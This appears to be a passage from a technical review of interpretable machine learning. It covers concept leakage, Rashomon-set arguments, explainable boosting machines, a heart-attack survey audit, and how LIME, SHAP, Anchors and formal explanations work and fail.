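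One test for leakage is whether the scores still predict the outcome among cases with identical true concepts. Among the patients with an opacity, everyone referred has a higher score than everyone not referred, so the AUC is 1. Without leakage it would be about 0.5. Another test is to round the scores to yes or no, retrain the second part and measure how much accuracy falls. This can overstate leakage, because rounding also removes real uncertainty about a blurred image.

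Leakage makes human corrections unreliable. Suppose a doctor looks at the x-ray of a patient with an opacity score of 0.6, confirms the opacity and sets the score to 1. The correction is right, but the model now refers a patient it had correctly decided not to refer. This is why even perfect corrections made some models less accurate in the robot experiments described earlier.

Adding "enlarged heart" to the list of concepts would remove the reason for the leak in this example. Developers can also train the second part on the true yes-or-no concepts, so that it never learns to use the values in between. This may reduce accuracy, as it did in the bird experiment by Koh and colleagues. Some of the advantage of joint training there may have come from leakage, which improves predictions by passing along information that the named concepts, and therefore the explanation, leave out.

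### Whether a logical trace is a faithful explanation

In a system such as DeepProbLog, the trace is faithful to the part of the computation where rules derive the output from the concept values. But "the car stopped because of a red light" is also a statement about the street, and it may be false if the network has learned a different meaning for "red light". In a bottleneck model with leakage, the trace can be incomplete even when its concepts are right, because the output depends on the exact concept scores.

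Anyone who presents such a trace as an explanation therefore needs separate evidence that the concepts mean what their names say. The most direct evidence is how accurately the model predicts the concepts on human-labelled cases, including combinations that are rare in the training data, such as a pedestrian at a green light. Testing for leakage is also necessary if the second part of the model uses scores instead of yes-or-no values.

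Formal proofs have the same weakness. Engineers can sometimes prove that a car's software will always stop the car when the concept "pedestrian" is true. But if the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the proof does not cover the pedestrian scenes it was meant for.

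## When rules match the accuracy of black-box models

Researchers disagree about whether an interpretable model has to be less accurate than a black box. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the common view that rule sets, decision trees and linear models are the easiest to interpret but often have modest accuracy, particularly on complex tasks. In 2018, Rudin called the belief that this trade-off is necessary a myth. She objected to comparing CART, a decision-tree program from 1984, with the latest deep networks, and argued that belief in the trade-off has kept many researchers from trying to build interpretable models.

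The two positions overlap, because Rudin and colleagues also accept that accuracy almost always falls once a model becomes extremely small. The two sides disagree about how often a readable model can match the best black box, and the answer depends on which models count as readable.

### Why many good models may include a simple one

In 2001, Leo Breiman described a conflict between accuracy and simplicity, which he called the Occam dilemma. In the same paper, he described the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect removes the dilemma, because a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one.

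Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. Let *F* be a class of models, *L*(*f*) the error of model *f* on the training data, and *f*\* the model in the class with the lowest error. The Rashomon set is

{*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ}

where θ is a small margin, such as one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

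The eight surgical patients from the first section have eight different combinations of features, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to predict their outcomes. One makes no mistakes, eight make one mistake and 28 make two. With θ at 0.25, which is far too loose for real use, the Rashomon set contains 37 of the 256 models, a ratio of 14%. Three of the 37 use a single condition, such as "predict a complication if over 60", which is wrong only for patients 4 and 5.

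To show why a large set helps, Semenova and colleagues first imagine that the simple models are a random sample of the whole class. If a share *r* of the class is in the Rashomon set, the chance that at least one of *k* simple models is in it is about

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 526 simple models in a class of 100,000, this chance is 99.5% if the ratio is 1%, but only 41% if the ratio is 0.1%.

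Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not really a random sample. Their more realistic argument assumes that models with nearly the same predictions have nearly the same error, and that every complex model has a simple model close to it. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain some model and every other model within a certain distance of it, and there is always a simple model within that distance, then the set must contain a simple model.

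Nobody can confirm in advance that rules will match a black-box model on a real task, because that depends on the error on future cases. An indirect sign is that several very different learning programs reach about the same accuracy. Semenova and colleagues measured what happens as the class of models grows to include deeper trees or formulas with higher powers. On all 52 data sets, the best model's error fell at first, while the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in the class that are nearly as accurate as the best one, grew or stayed about the same. The error then levelled off and the ratio shrank, because the extra complexity mostly added bad models.

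However, a model counts as "simple" in these theorems if it comes from a smaller class, and people may still be unable to read it. A formula with fourth powers is simpler than one with tenth powers, but neither is easy to follow. Rule lists with five literals also closely approximate very few complex models, so a tight limit on length can violate the second assumption even when the Rashomon set is large.

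### How noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noisy outcomes help explain why Rashomon sets are often large. An outcome is noisy if the recorded features do not fully determine it. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years depends partly on later events, such as whether they find a job.

Label noise makes a model's measured error less reliable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases. If noise flips 20% of the labels at random, the model's error rate rises to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. The variance of the error on a single case is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the error rate, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19. With 200 cases, the measured error is typically off by 3.1 percentage points instead of 2.1.

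This widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new cases, because a search through many models tends to pick one that was lucky on the training data. The main term in Semenova and colleagues' limit on the gap is

√( (2σ² / *n*) × ln(*M* / δ) )

where σ² is the largest variance among the good models, *M* is the number of good models, *n* is the number of training cases and δ is the chance that the limit fails.

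In the third step, people who test their models on held-out data notice the gap and switch to simpler ones. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four data sets and found that the best depth for a CART tree fell as they added noise.

Finally, good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. Adding another level of questions greatly increases the number of possible trees, but most of the new ones are bad. Semenova and colleagues prove this for full trees with yes-or-no features, under two main assumptions. Each leaf of a good tree must classify clearly more training cases correctly than incorrectly, and some of the features must be too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. Someone who has moved to a simpler class may therefore find an even simpler good model within it.

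In further tests on 12 data sets, they flipped up to 25% of the labels and counted the good decision trees up to four levels deep. On average, the count rose as more labels were flipped. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets is supported more by experiments like these than by tight theorems.

The formula also suggests a limit to the argument. All else equal, increasing the training data from 200 to 200,000 cases makes the term about 32 times smaller, so noise is much less of a problem for a complex model. Noise limits the accuracy of every model, but the underlying pattern can still be complicated, and with enough data a black box can learn it from noisy labels.

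In the 2025 paper, Rudin separates noisy problems from those with little noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so noise does not limit accuracy in the same way. Very complex networks dominate work on images and language, and she accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems. Her example of a noisy problem is her own work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, where boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, a weighted sum of the features converted to a probability. She also cites Bruce Hoadley, a designer of credit scores, who told Breiman in 2001 that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin considers this result the norm, though Breiman thought it was an exception.

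The TT-SPARSE results in an earlier section fit Rudin's distinction, though two examples are too few to settle which view is right. The rules were much less accurate than the black box on forest cover type, where the features nearly determined the outcome, and nearly matched it on COMPAS, where neither model predicted well.

Rudin and Breiman also seem to have meant different things by "simple". Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a carefully optimised tree or an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature. She thinks Breiman meant only linear formulas and CART trees. A linear formula must change the risk by the same amount for every extra year of age, while a curve can fall steeply through a person's twenties and then level off.

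### How an explainable boosting machine works

Much of the strongest evidence that readable models can match black boxes comes from additive models, and especially from the explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM calculates a score of the form

score = β + Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

where β is a starting value, each *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is a curve for one feature, and each *f*<sub>*ij*</sub> is a term for a pair of features that matter jointly. For yes-or-no outcomes, the program converts the score to a probability.

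Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how the program learns the curves. It fits a shallow tree to the current errors using only the first feature, then another using only the second, and so on, cycling through all the features many times. Since each tree uses one feature, adding up all the trees for age gives a single step-shaped curve for age. The program also looks for useful pairs of features. To make the curves more stable, it repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the results.

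Suppose a patient's starting value is −3.0. Being 67 adds 1.1, diabetes adds 0.5, smoking adds 0.4, and the combination of age and smoking adds 0.1. The total is −0.9, which gives a probability of 29%. A doctor can see every contribution and plot the age curve to check whether it makes medical sense.

Liyanage and Thayasivam cite AUC figures from the documentation of InterpretML, the software that provides EBMs. On census income, the EBM scored 0.928 and the boosted-tree program XGBoost scored 0.927. Both scored 0.981 on credit card fraud. On heart disease, the EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851, but logistic regression scored 0.895, so the small data set may have suited XGBoost badly. InterpretML's developers also have an obvious interest in results that favor EBMs, so outside comparisons are more useful.

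### The cardiovascular screening audit

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on a 2022 US telephone health survey. The models had to identify which of the 442,067 respondents had reported a past heart attack (5.7% had). The researchers repeated each experiment with five random splits of the data and tuned the models without using the test cases.

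Earlier studies of this survey typically report an AUC of about 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suspected target leakage, which occurs when a feature is a consequence of the outcome (unlike the concept leakage in the previous section). The full set of 39 features included any past diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and any past chest CT scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack, so these two features partly reveal whether the patient has had one. The table shows the AUC with all the features, without those two, and with only 15 features that people can report without having seen a doctor.

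| Model | 39 features | 37 features | 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 | 0.8178 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |
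| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

Removing the two features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. Adding artificial heart attack cases to balance the training data, as many studies do, also had a larger effect than the choice of model, reducing the AUC from 0.843 to 0.809.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to compare the EBM with the other models. An ordinary significance test can miss a difference because a study is too small, so finding "no significant difference" does not show that two models are equally good. In a non-inferiority test, researchers assume that the new model is worse by more than a margin they chose beforehand, and they need evidence to reject that assumption. The margin here was 0.005, or five in every thousand pairs of one person with a past heart attack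 and one without. The EBM passed against all nine alternatives. A stricter test for equivalence also requires that the EBM is not better by more than 0.005. With 37 features, it passed that test against all the alternatives except TabPFN v2, which trailed it by 0.0042, with a plausible range of 0.0031 to 0.0053.

However, the test was not very demanding. With 37 features, all ten models were within 0.0045 of one another, so even the worst was within the margin of the best. Logistic regression was only 0.0035 behind TabICL. The audit is therefore strong evidence that more complex models gained almost nothing on this survey, but it cannot show whether an EBM would match black boxes on data where they clearly beat logistic regression.

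The result held when Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied the 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 respondents from 2023, using 34 features that both surveys recorded. The EBM scored 0.8395 and the best model 0.8411. All of these figures concern past heart attacks that people survived and remembered, so they don't show how well the models would predict future ones.

### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN v2 and TabICL are tabular foundation models, a newer kind of black box. Developers pretrain such a model on many other tables. A user then gives it labelled cases together with new ones, and it predicts the labels of the new cases without further training.

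In the audit, TabICL matched the best boosted trees without any tuning. But it led the EBM by only 0.001 and took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second. TabPFN v2 scored lowest, possibly because it worked from samples of 10,000 cases, whereas TabICL received all 265,240 training cases. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also checked whether a foundation model might do better for people the survey had under-sampled, but in the most under-sampled fifth, CatBoost beat TabICL by 0.0029.

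Both foundation models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate. If the noise argument is right, newer models will still gain little accuracy on surveys like this one, because a better model cannot recover information missing from the survey. They are more likely to outperform the rules where the features nearly determine the outcome.

### A benchmark of 216 data sets

One survey cannot show how well readable models perform in general. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 data sets and seven methods for yes-or-no predictions on 79. The paper describes these as 16 interpretable methods, although four appear in both groups.

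The methods had a clear ranking for predicting numbers, with EBMs first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, ranked next, along with a second kind of additive model and a method that adds powers and products of features to a linear formula. Decision trees, plain linear models and the rest ranked last. The ranking changed little when the researchers used different ranges of outcomes for training and testing.

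For yes-or-no predictions, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank reliably. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would perform best from dataset properties such as the number of cases, the number of features and how much the classes overlap. This worked reasonably well for numeric outcomes but hardly at all for yes-or-no outcomes, so people with a classification task need to try several methods.

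The benchmark contains no boosted trees, random forests or ordinary neural networks, so it cannot show how much less accurate readable models are than black boxes. If trees and logistic regression do about as well as an EBM on a task, a black box might match or beat all three. The benchmark does show that interpretable models differ widely in accuracy, at least when the task is to predict a number.

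*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared interpretable models with black boxes. Billa and colleagues describe the results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but note that the study focused on additive models and left out other readable methods.

### What short rules give up

Additive models and rule lists have different strengths, so results for additive models are weak evidence that rules match black boxes, although people often cite them for this. An EBM with 37 features has 37 curves, each with many steps, plus terms for pairs of features. A person can study each curve, but nobody could write the model on a card or work through it from memory. A short rule list is simple enough for both because it ignores most features and reduces the others to one or two cut-offs. If risk rises steadily between ages 40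 and 80, the rule "over 60" assigns the same risk at 61 and 79, while a curve can assign different risks.

Rules written with "and" and "or" also get long when they have to describe many small effects. An m-of-n rule is much shorter but works only if its conditions matter about equally, whereas a sum handles unequal effects easily.

Rules have the advantage when several conditions matter only in combination. Suppose there are three conditions, every combination of them is equally common, and a complication occurs when exactly one or all three hold. Knowing any one or two of the conditions doesn't help predict the outcome, so an EBM limited to single features and pairs predicts a 50% risk for everyone. Four rules with 12 literals in total describe the pattern exactly.

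Studies that find a cost tend to involve trees, rule lists or other simple models:

- Garouani and colleagues cite a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which ensembles, which combine many models, predicted better than decision trees and decision lists.
- Obster studied bicycle traffic in four cities and found that the more interpretable models were less accurate.
- The network of Elhadri and colleagues, which keeps most of an ordinary network, beat standard interpretable models on all but one of their data sets. It was itself slightly behind XGBoost on several.
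- In the comparison on 42 data sets described earlier, a version of FLARE with about 33 rules was almost five points behind boosted trees.

These results are compatible with the screening audit, since a hospital might lose no accuracy by replacing boosted trees with an EBM and still lose several points by replacing the EBM with five rules. Short rules sometimes match a black box, as CORELS did with COMPAS, but COMPAS was a weak predictor. Matching a well-tuned boosted model is better evidence that rules can be as accurate as black boxes. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data, so comparing rules only with a neural network may understate how much accuracy they lose.

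### Conditions for matching a black box

The theory and the experiments together suggest five conditions under which a readable model is likely to keep up on a table of data.

- The features already mean something and carry most of the available information. Someone has then done the work that a deep network would otherwise do when it turns raw data into useful features.
- The outcome is noisy for the amount of data available. A few hundred patients with an uncertain outcome favour a simple model more than half a million precise measurements do.
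- The pattern suits the form of the model. Additive curves need most of the effect to come from single features and pairs, and they lose accuracy when larger combinations dominate. Short rules can express a few larger combinations but need most of the other features to be unimportant.
- The program searches thoroughly enough to find a good short model if there is one.
- The limit on length leaves room for the pattern. Forcing a model from 50 literals down to five can remove a real effect.

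More search does not always improve accuracy. In the benchmark by Billa and colleagues, the optimal trees from GOSDT were much smaller than greedy trees, but the greedy trees were slightly more accurate and took about a hundredth of the time to train. NeuroRule's results suggest that on easy tasks, rules can be shortened with almost no loss of accuracy.

None of these conditions guarantees a match, and people usually cannot measure noise or interactions before they build a model. The practical test is to remove any features that leak the outcome, train both the readable model and a well-tuned boosted model on the rest, and compare them on held-out cases. If the boosted model barely beats logistic regression, a short and accurate model may well exist. If it does far better, an EBM may recover much of the difference, but rules may need to be long.

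The right margin also depends on the decision. An AUC difference of 0.005 might be trivial when deciding who gets a leaflet about heart health but serious when deciding who gets a scan. Choosing the margin before seeing the results, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did, stops people from calling whatever gap they find small enough.

### Images and signals

Images, sound and other raw signals fail the first condition, because a single pixel or sound sample means almost nothing. Predicting from an x-ray whether a patient will die within five years is a very noisy task, but short rules about pixel brightness would still be useless for it. The Rashomon argument only works if the simple models can approximate the complex ones, and these rules come nowhere near the networks that recognise shapes.

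Rudin and colleagues nevertheless write that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks. They use "interpretable" more loosely here than they do for tabular data. Rudin claims only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Such models still contain a deep network, and people can follow only part of the computation. For example, the concept bottleneck models described earlier matched a standard network on knee x-rays and were less accurate on birds, but their accuracy on both tasks depended on a network that nobody could read.

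Rules can still be accurate if someone first turns the signal into meaningful measurements, such as a patient's heart rate or the width of a joint. However, if those measurements leave out useful information, the rules are at a disadvantage compared with a network that uses the whole signal.

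## Rules compared with explanations added afterwards

If an organisation finds no interpretable model accurate enough, it can keep its black box and explain each prediction afterwards, usually with LIME or SHAP. Both methods run the black box on altered versions of a case, which lets them work on any model but also causes many of their faults.

### How LIME and SHAP calculate an explanation

LIME comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It divides an input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a photograph. It deletes random pieces to make thousands of variants, runs the black box on each one and fits a weighted sum to the outputs by minimising

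Σ<sub>*z*</sub> π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where *f*(*z*) is the black box's output for variant *z* and *g*(*z*) is the output of the weighted sum. The factor π(*z*) shrinks as the variant becomes less like the original. The sum may use only a few pieces, often ten, and their weights form the explanation. For numerical tables, LIME adds random noise to the features instead of deleting pieces.

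SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. Suppose half of all patients are over 60 and half smoke, independently of age. A model predicts the following risks of a complication.

| | Non-smoker | Smoker |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or under | 10% | 20% |
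| Over 60 | 30% | 80% |

The average risk is 35%, so for a smoker over 60 there are 45 percentage points to divide between age and smoking. The average rises to 55% if we know only the patient's age, and to 50% if we know only that the patient smokes. Each feature's credit depends on which one is considered first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

| Order | Credit for age | Credit for smoking |
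|---|---|---|
| Age first | 55 − 35 = 20 | 80 − 55 = 25 |
| Smoking first | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 35 = 15 |
| Average | 25 | 20 |

For *d* features, the credit for feature *i* is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every group of the other features and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction given the features in *S*. Lundberg and Lee show that only this division has three properties: the credits add up to the prediction, absent features get nothing, and a feature's credit never falls when a model changes to rely on it more.

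People can easily misread these credits. Smoking gets 20 points here, but if the same patient didn't smoke, the model would predict 30% instead of 80%, a fall of 50 points.

The credits also depend on how SHAP fills in the features it leaves out. Suppose a model uses only age and predicts 50% for patients over 60 and 10% for everyone else. In the hospital's records, everyone over 60 smokes and nobody else does. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the average prediction over patients who share the known features. Smoking then reveals whether a patient is over 60, so each feature gets 10 points even though the model ignores smoking. Most programs simplify the calculation by filling in each missing feature independently. Smoking then correctly gets nothing, but the program has to run the model on non-smokers over 60, who never appear in the records.

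### Testing Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that matched the black box on every input could be used in its place. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

A surrogate that imitates the whole model exactly could replace it, but other kinds of explanation can be exact without replacing the model. For example, "The model would have approved this loan if you had $5,000 less debt" is a counterfactual explanation, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Rudin objects to counterfactual explanations on practical grounds, because several changes might reverse the decision and the lender doesn't know which is easiest for the applicant.

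The 90% figure is also easy to misread, because fidelity measures how often the surrogate's outputs match the black box's, not whether its reasons are correct. Suppose a surrogate matches a lender's black box on 900 of 1,000 applications. The lender can find the other 100 by running both models, and can withhold the surrogate's explanations for them. But it can't tell how many of the 900 matching cases come with a wrong reason, so the share of wrong explanations could be much higher than 10%.

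An approximation can still be useful if people know how large its error is and check what it suggests. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a diabetes model that imitated the model imperfectly but led a physician to a real flaw in it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can measure how well its weighted sum fits the model's predictions for variants of the input and show the user the result.

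Rudin's stronger point is that two models can agree without using the same features. For example, a black box might predict arrest using only age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data sets she has studied, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with a rule based on race. The explanation "the model predicts arrest because you are Black" would then be false. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear in age, so race may have accounted for part of what the linear formula missed. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

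In the forest simulations by Mairhöfer and colleagues, some surrogates matched the forest's predictions using different variables, which supports her argument. The problem is worst for surrogates trained only on real cases, where race and criminal history vary together. A method that changes race and holds everything else fixed can separate their effects. LIME and the usual version of SHAP do something close to this, but they use unrealistic inputs.

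Rudin argues that an explanation gives developers a second model to debug. If LIME attributes an x-ray model's prediction to a patch of rib, either the model or LIME could be wrong. But a second model can expose faults in the first. Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on x-rays, a label for the type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this.

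### Models built to hide what they use

A dishonest owner can exploit the unrealistic inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that judged real cases by race or gender alone but behaved harmlessly on most of the artificial variants. The explanations usually ranked a harmless feature as most important. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, and fooling it made the models depart from their discriminatory rule on 9% to 25% of test cases.

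*Rule of Thumb* (2026) later tested a model of this kind and found that SHAP ranked race first in only 4% of explanations and a decoy feature first in 87%. The paper's own method ranked race first in 90.5%, but someone who knew about this method might design a model to fool it too. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews a proof that such deception remains possible even when the predictions are public, as long as auditors rely on post-hoc explanations and don't inspect the model itself.

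These experiments show that post-hoc explanations can't certify a model whose owner may be dishonest, but they don't measure how often LIME and SHAP mislead people about ordinary models. A simpler audit that compared decisions across groups would have exposed the models that Slack and colleagues built, because those models' decisions depended entirely on race or gender.

### When explanations disagree

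Explanations of ordinary models often conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each feature.

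For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of explanation methods put fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed on about 95% of the most important patches, but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. In 86% of responses to a separate study, practitioners either settled disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

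Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.05 for each year of age and the average patient is 60. A gradient method reports the slope, 0.05, for everyone. SHAP multiplies the slope by the patient's difference from the average age, so age gets 0 for a 60-year-old and 1.0 for an 80-year-old. Both results are correct. This difference may explain why the gradient methods fell into two groups in the comparison by Krishna and colleagues. Methods that report the slope agreed with each other, as did those that multiply it by the feature's value, but the two groups disagreed strongly.

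SHAP can give different results for the same question when someone runs it twice on the same model and case. An exact calculation for *d* features needs 2<sup>*d*−1</sup> groups per feature, so programs work from samples, which vary between runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated the calculation five times using 100 background records each time. For one neural network trained on a large lending data set, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. On two smaller data sets, the usual top feature stayed first in about 96% of runs. Large shifts in ranking also occurred in predictions where the model's confidence was very high.

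Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating SHAP and reporting the range of answers to show users how stable it is, but this takes a lot of computing time. A single run on 9,000 loan cases took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per case.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that an explanation is right, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on the explainable boosting machine in their heart attack survey, which gives the exact importance of every feature. Their published scores imply that SHAP put about 86% of feature pairs in the right order with 25 samples and 93% with 500. LIME stayed near 81%, and only about six of its top ten features were in the true top ten. LIME explains single predictions, so adding up its weights to get an overall ranking may put it at a disadvantage. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to small, readable text classifiers,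 it found more than 90% of the features the classifiers used. LIME may therefore be better at finding which features a model uses than at ranking them.

### What post-hoc methods do well

Post-hoc methods can examine a black-box model without changing it. They are therefore an option for a hospital that may be unable to replace a model it has bought, and for an outside auditor, who certainly can't replace it. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) gives this separation of explanation from model as the reason post-hoc methods appeal to researchers who use deep networks. The separation matters most for images and text, where short rules over raw inputs are useless.

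Explanations added afterwards are also useful for finding bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. On websites about the same subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. A version trained without many of these misleading words was less accurate on the posts, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the websites.

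Another experiment used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, ten trusted it. After the students also saw LIME's explanations, only three did.

A developer can tolerate some wrong explanations because each explanation is a lead to check, for example by testing the classifier on a husky in snow. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes this view and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other tests. It also lets developers control during training how much explanation methods disagree, although methods that agree can still be wrong.

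A person refused a loan needs a more reliable explanation. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. Even if the applicant proves that the stated reason is false, the bank can reply that the model's decision was based on something else.

Developers can edit a readable model directly, but deleting sex from the model may not close a gap in detection rates between women and men. With a single threshold, the explainable boosting machine detected 75.4% of past heart attacks among women and 89.0% among men. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other features partly stand in for sex. Also adjusting the starting score separately for men and women reduced it to 1.0 point. Setting separate thresholds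 for XGBoost, a black box, worked about equally well, leaving a gap of 1.1 points. With the readable model, however, anyone could see exactly what the developers had changed.

### Readable models can give conflicting reasons too

Readable models can also mislead. For the clinic's eight surgical patients, the rules "over 60", "smoker" and "high blood pressure" each classify six correctly. Patient 1 meets all three conditions, so three equally accurate models would make the same prediction for this patient, each for a different reason. Each reason is true of its own model, but a patient who takes it as the medical cause will be misled.

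This happens whenever the Rashomon set, the collection of nearly equally good models, contains models that rely on different features. Hwang and colleagues found that, on small data sets, retraining the black box generally changed its explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. Rudin considers the variety of models an advantage because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. That helps the people who build the model. For someone affected by a prediction, a readable model's explanation does match how the prediction was made, but it may still depend on which model the expert chose.

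### Local rules and proofs

Anchors explains a single prediction with a rule instead of a list of weights. It looks for a short rule under which the black box almost always gives the same prediction, even when the other features change. Garouani and colleagues class Anchors as a local method, like LIME.

Suppose the clinic's black box predicts a complication when at least two of the three conditions hold, and each condition is equally likely to be present or absent. For patient 1, fixing "over 60" preserves the prediction in three quarters of the variants. Fixing "over 60 and smoker" preserves it in all of them, so a user who requires 95% would get that rule. Unlike LIME's weights, the rule shows which other patients it covers. But a rule that holds for 95% of variants can fail on the rest, and the percentage depends on how the program generates the variants.

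Formal explanations, also called abductive explanations, replace this percentage with a proof. Each gives a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A program can find such a set by starting with every feature fixed and releasing them one at a time. After each release, a solver searches for values of the released features that would change the prediction. If it finds any, the program fixes the feature it just released. For patient 1, the program can release blood pressure but must then keep both age and smoking fixed. Releasing the features in a different order would give another pair, so a prediction can have more than one formal explanation.

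These proofs can detect some kinds of discrimination that LIME and SHAP can miss. If changing an applicant's race alone reverses the decision, every valid formal explanation must include race. However, the guarantee covers only the range of inputs given to the solver, and it doesn't show that the model's reasons are fair or medically sound.

Formal explanations take a lot of computation. The procedure above needs one search per feature, or 784 searches for a 28-by-28-pixel image, and each search can take exponential time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds this up by building a much smaller network, designed so that any set of features that guarantees its prediction also guarantees the original network's. *FAME* (2026) uses approximate calculations that are still safe to rely on, and gives the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a common deep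 image network, on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. The sets it finds may be larger than necessary, so the paper also provides a way to limit how much larger, though a person may still learn very little from a list of pixels.

A rule set joined by "or" gives similar guarantees without a solver. In Rudin's example, the model refuses a loan if the applicant has a recent missed payment and a high share of late accounts, or meets any of several other rules. Even if the model has hundreds of rules, a single matching rule is enough to explain a refusal. However, an applicant who fixes that problem may still match another rule. Approvals also lack an equally short explanation, because explaining one requires showing that no rule applies.

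### Where extracted rules fit

Rudin's objection applies to extracted rules when they are used to explain a black-box model. If a hospital keeps its neural network and gives staff a tree extracted from it, the tree gets some of the network's outputs wrong and may give the wrong reasons for others.

If the hospital uses the tree to make the predictions, the tree no longer has to describe the network correctly, but it has to be accurate enough by itself. The hospital can't cite the network's accuracy as evidence that the tree is accurate, and being able to read the tree doesn't show that staff understand the network.

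The table compares the main options. "Accuracy risk" is the risk of predicting less accurately than the black box.

| Option | Faithfulness | Scope | Accuracy risk | Effort | Correctability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Approximate, with an error that can be measured | One prediction | None | Thousands of model runs per case | Can reveal faults, but developers must fix the black box |
| SHAP | Exact under its own definition, but usually estimated | One prediction, or an average over many | None | High for many features or repeated runs | Same as LIME |
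| Anchors | Holds for a chosen share of variants | One prediction and similar cases | None | Many model runs per case | Same as LIME |
| Formal explanation | Proved for a stated range of inputs | One prediction | None | Very high, and requires the model's internals | Same as LIME |
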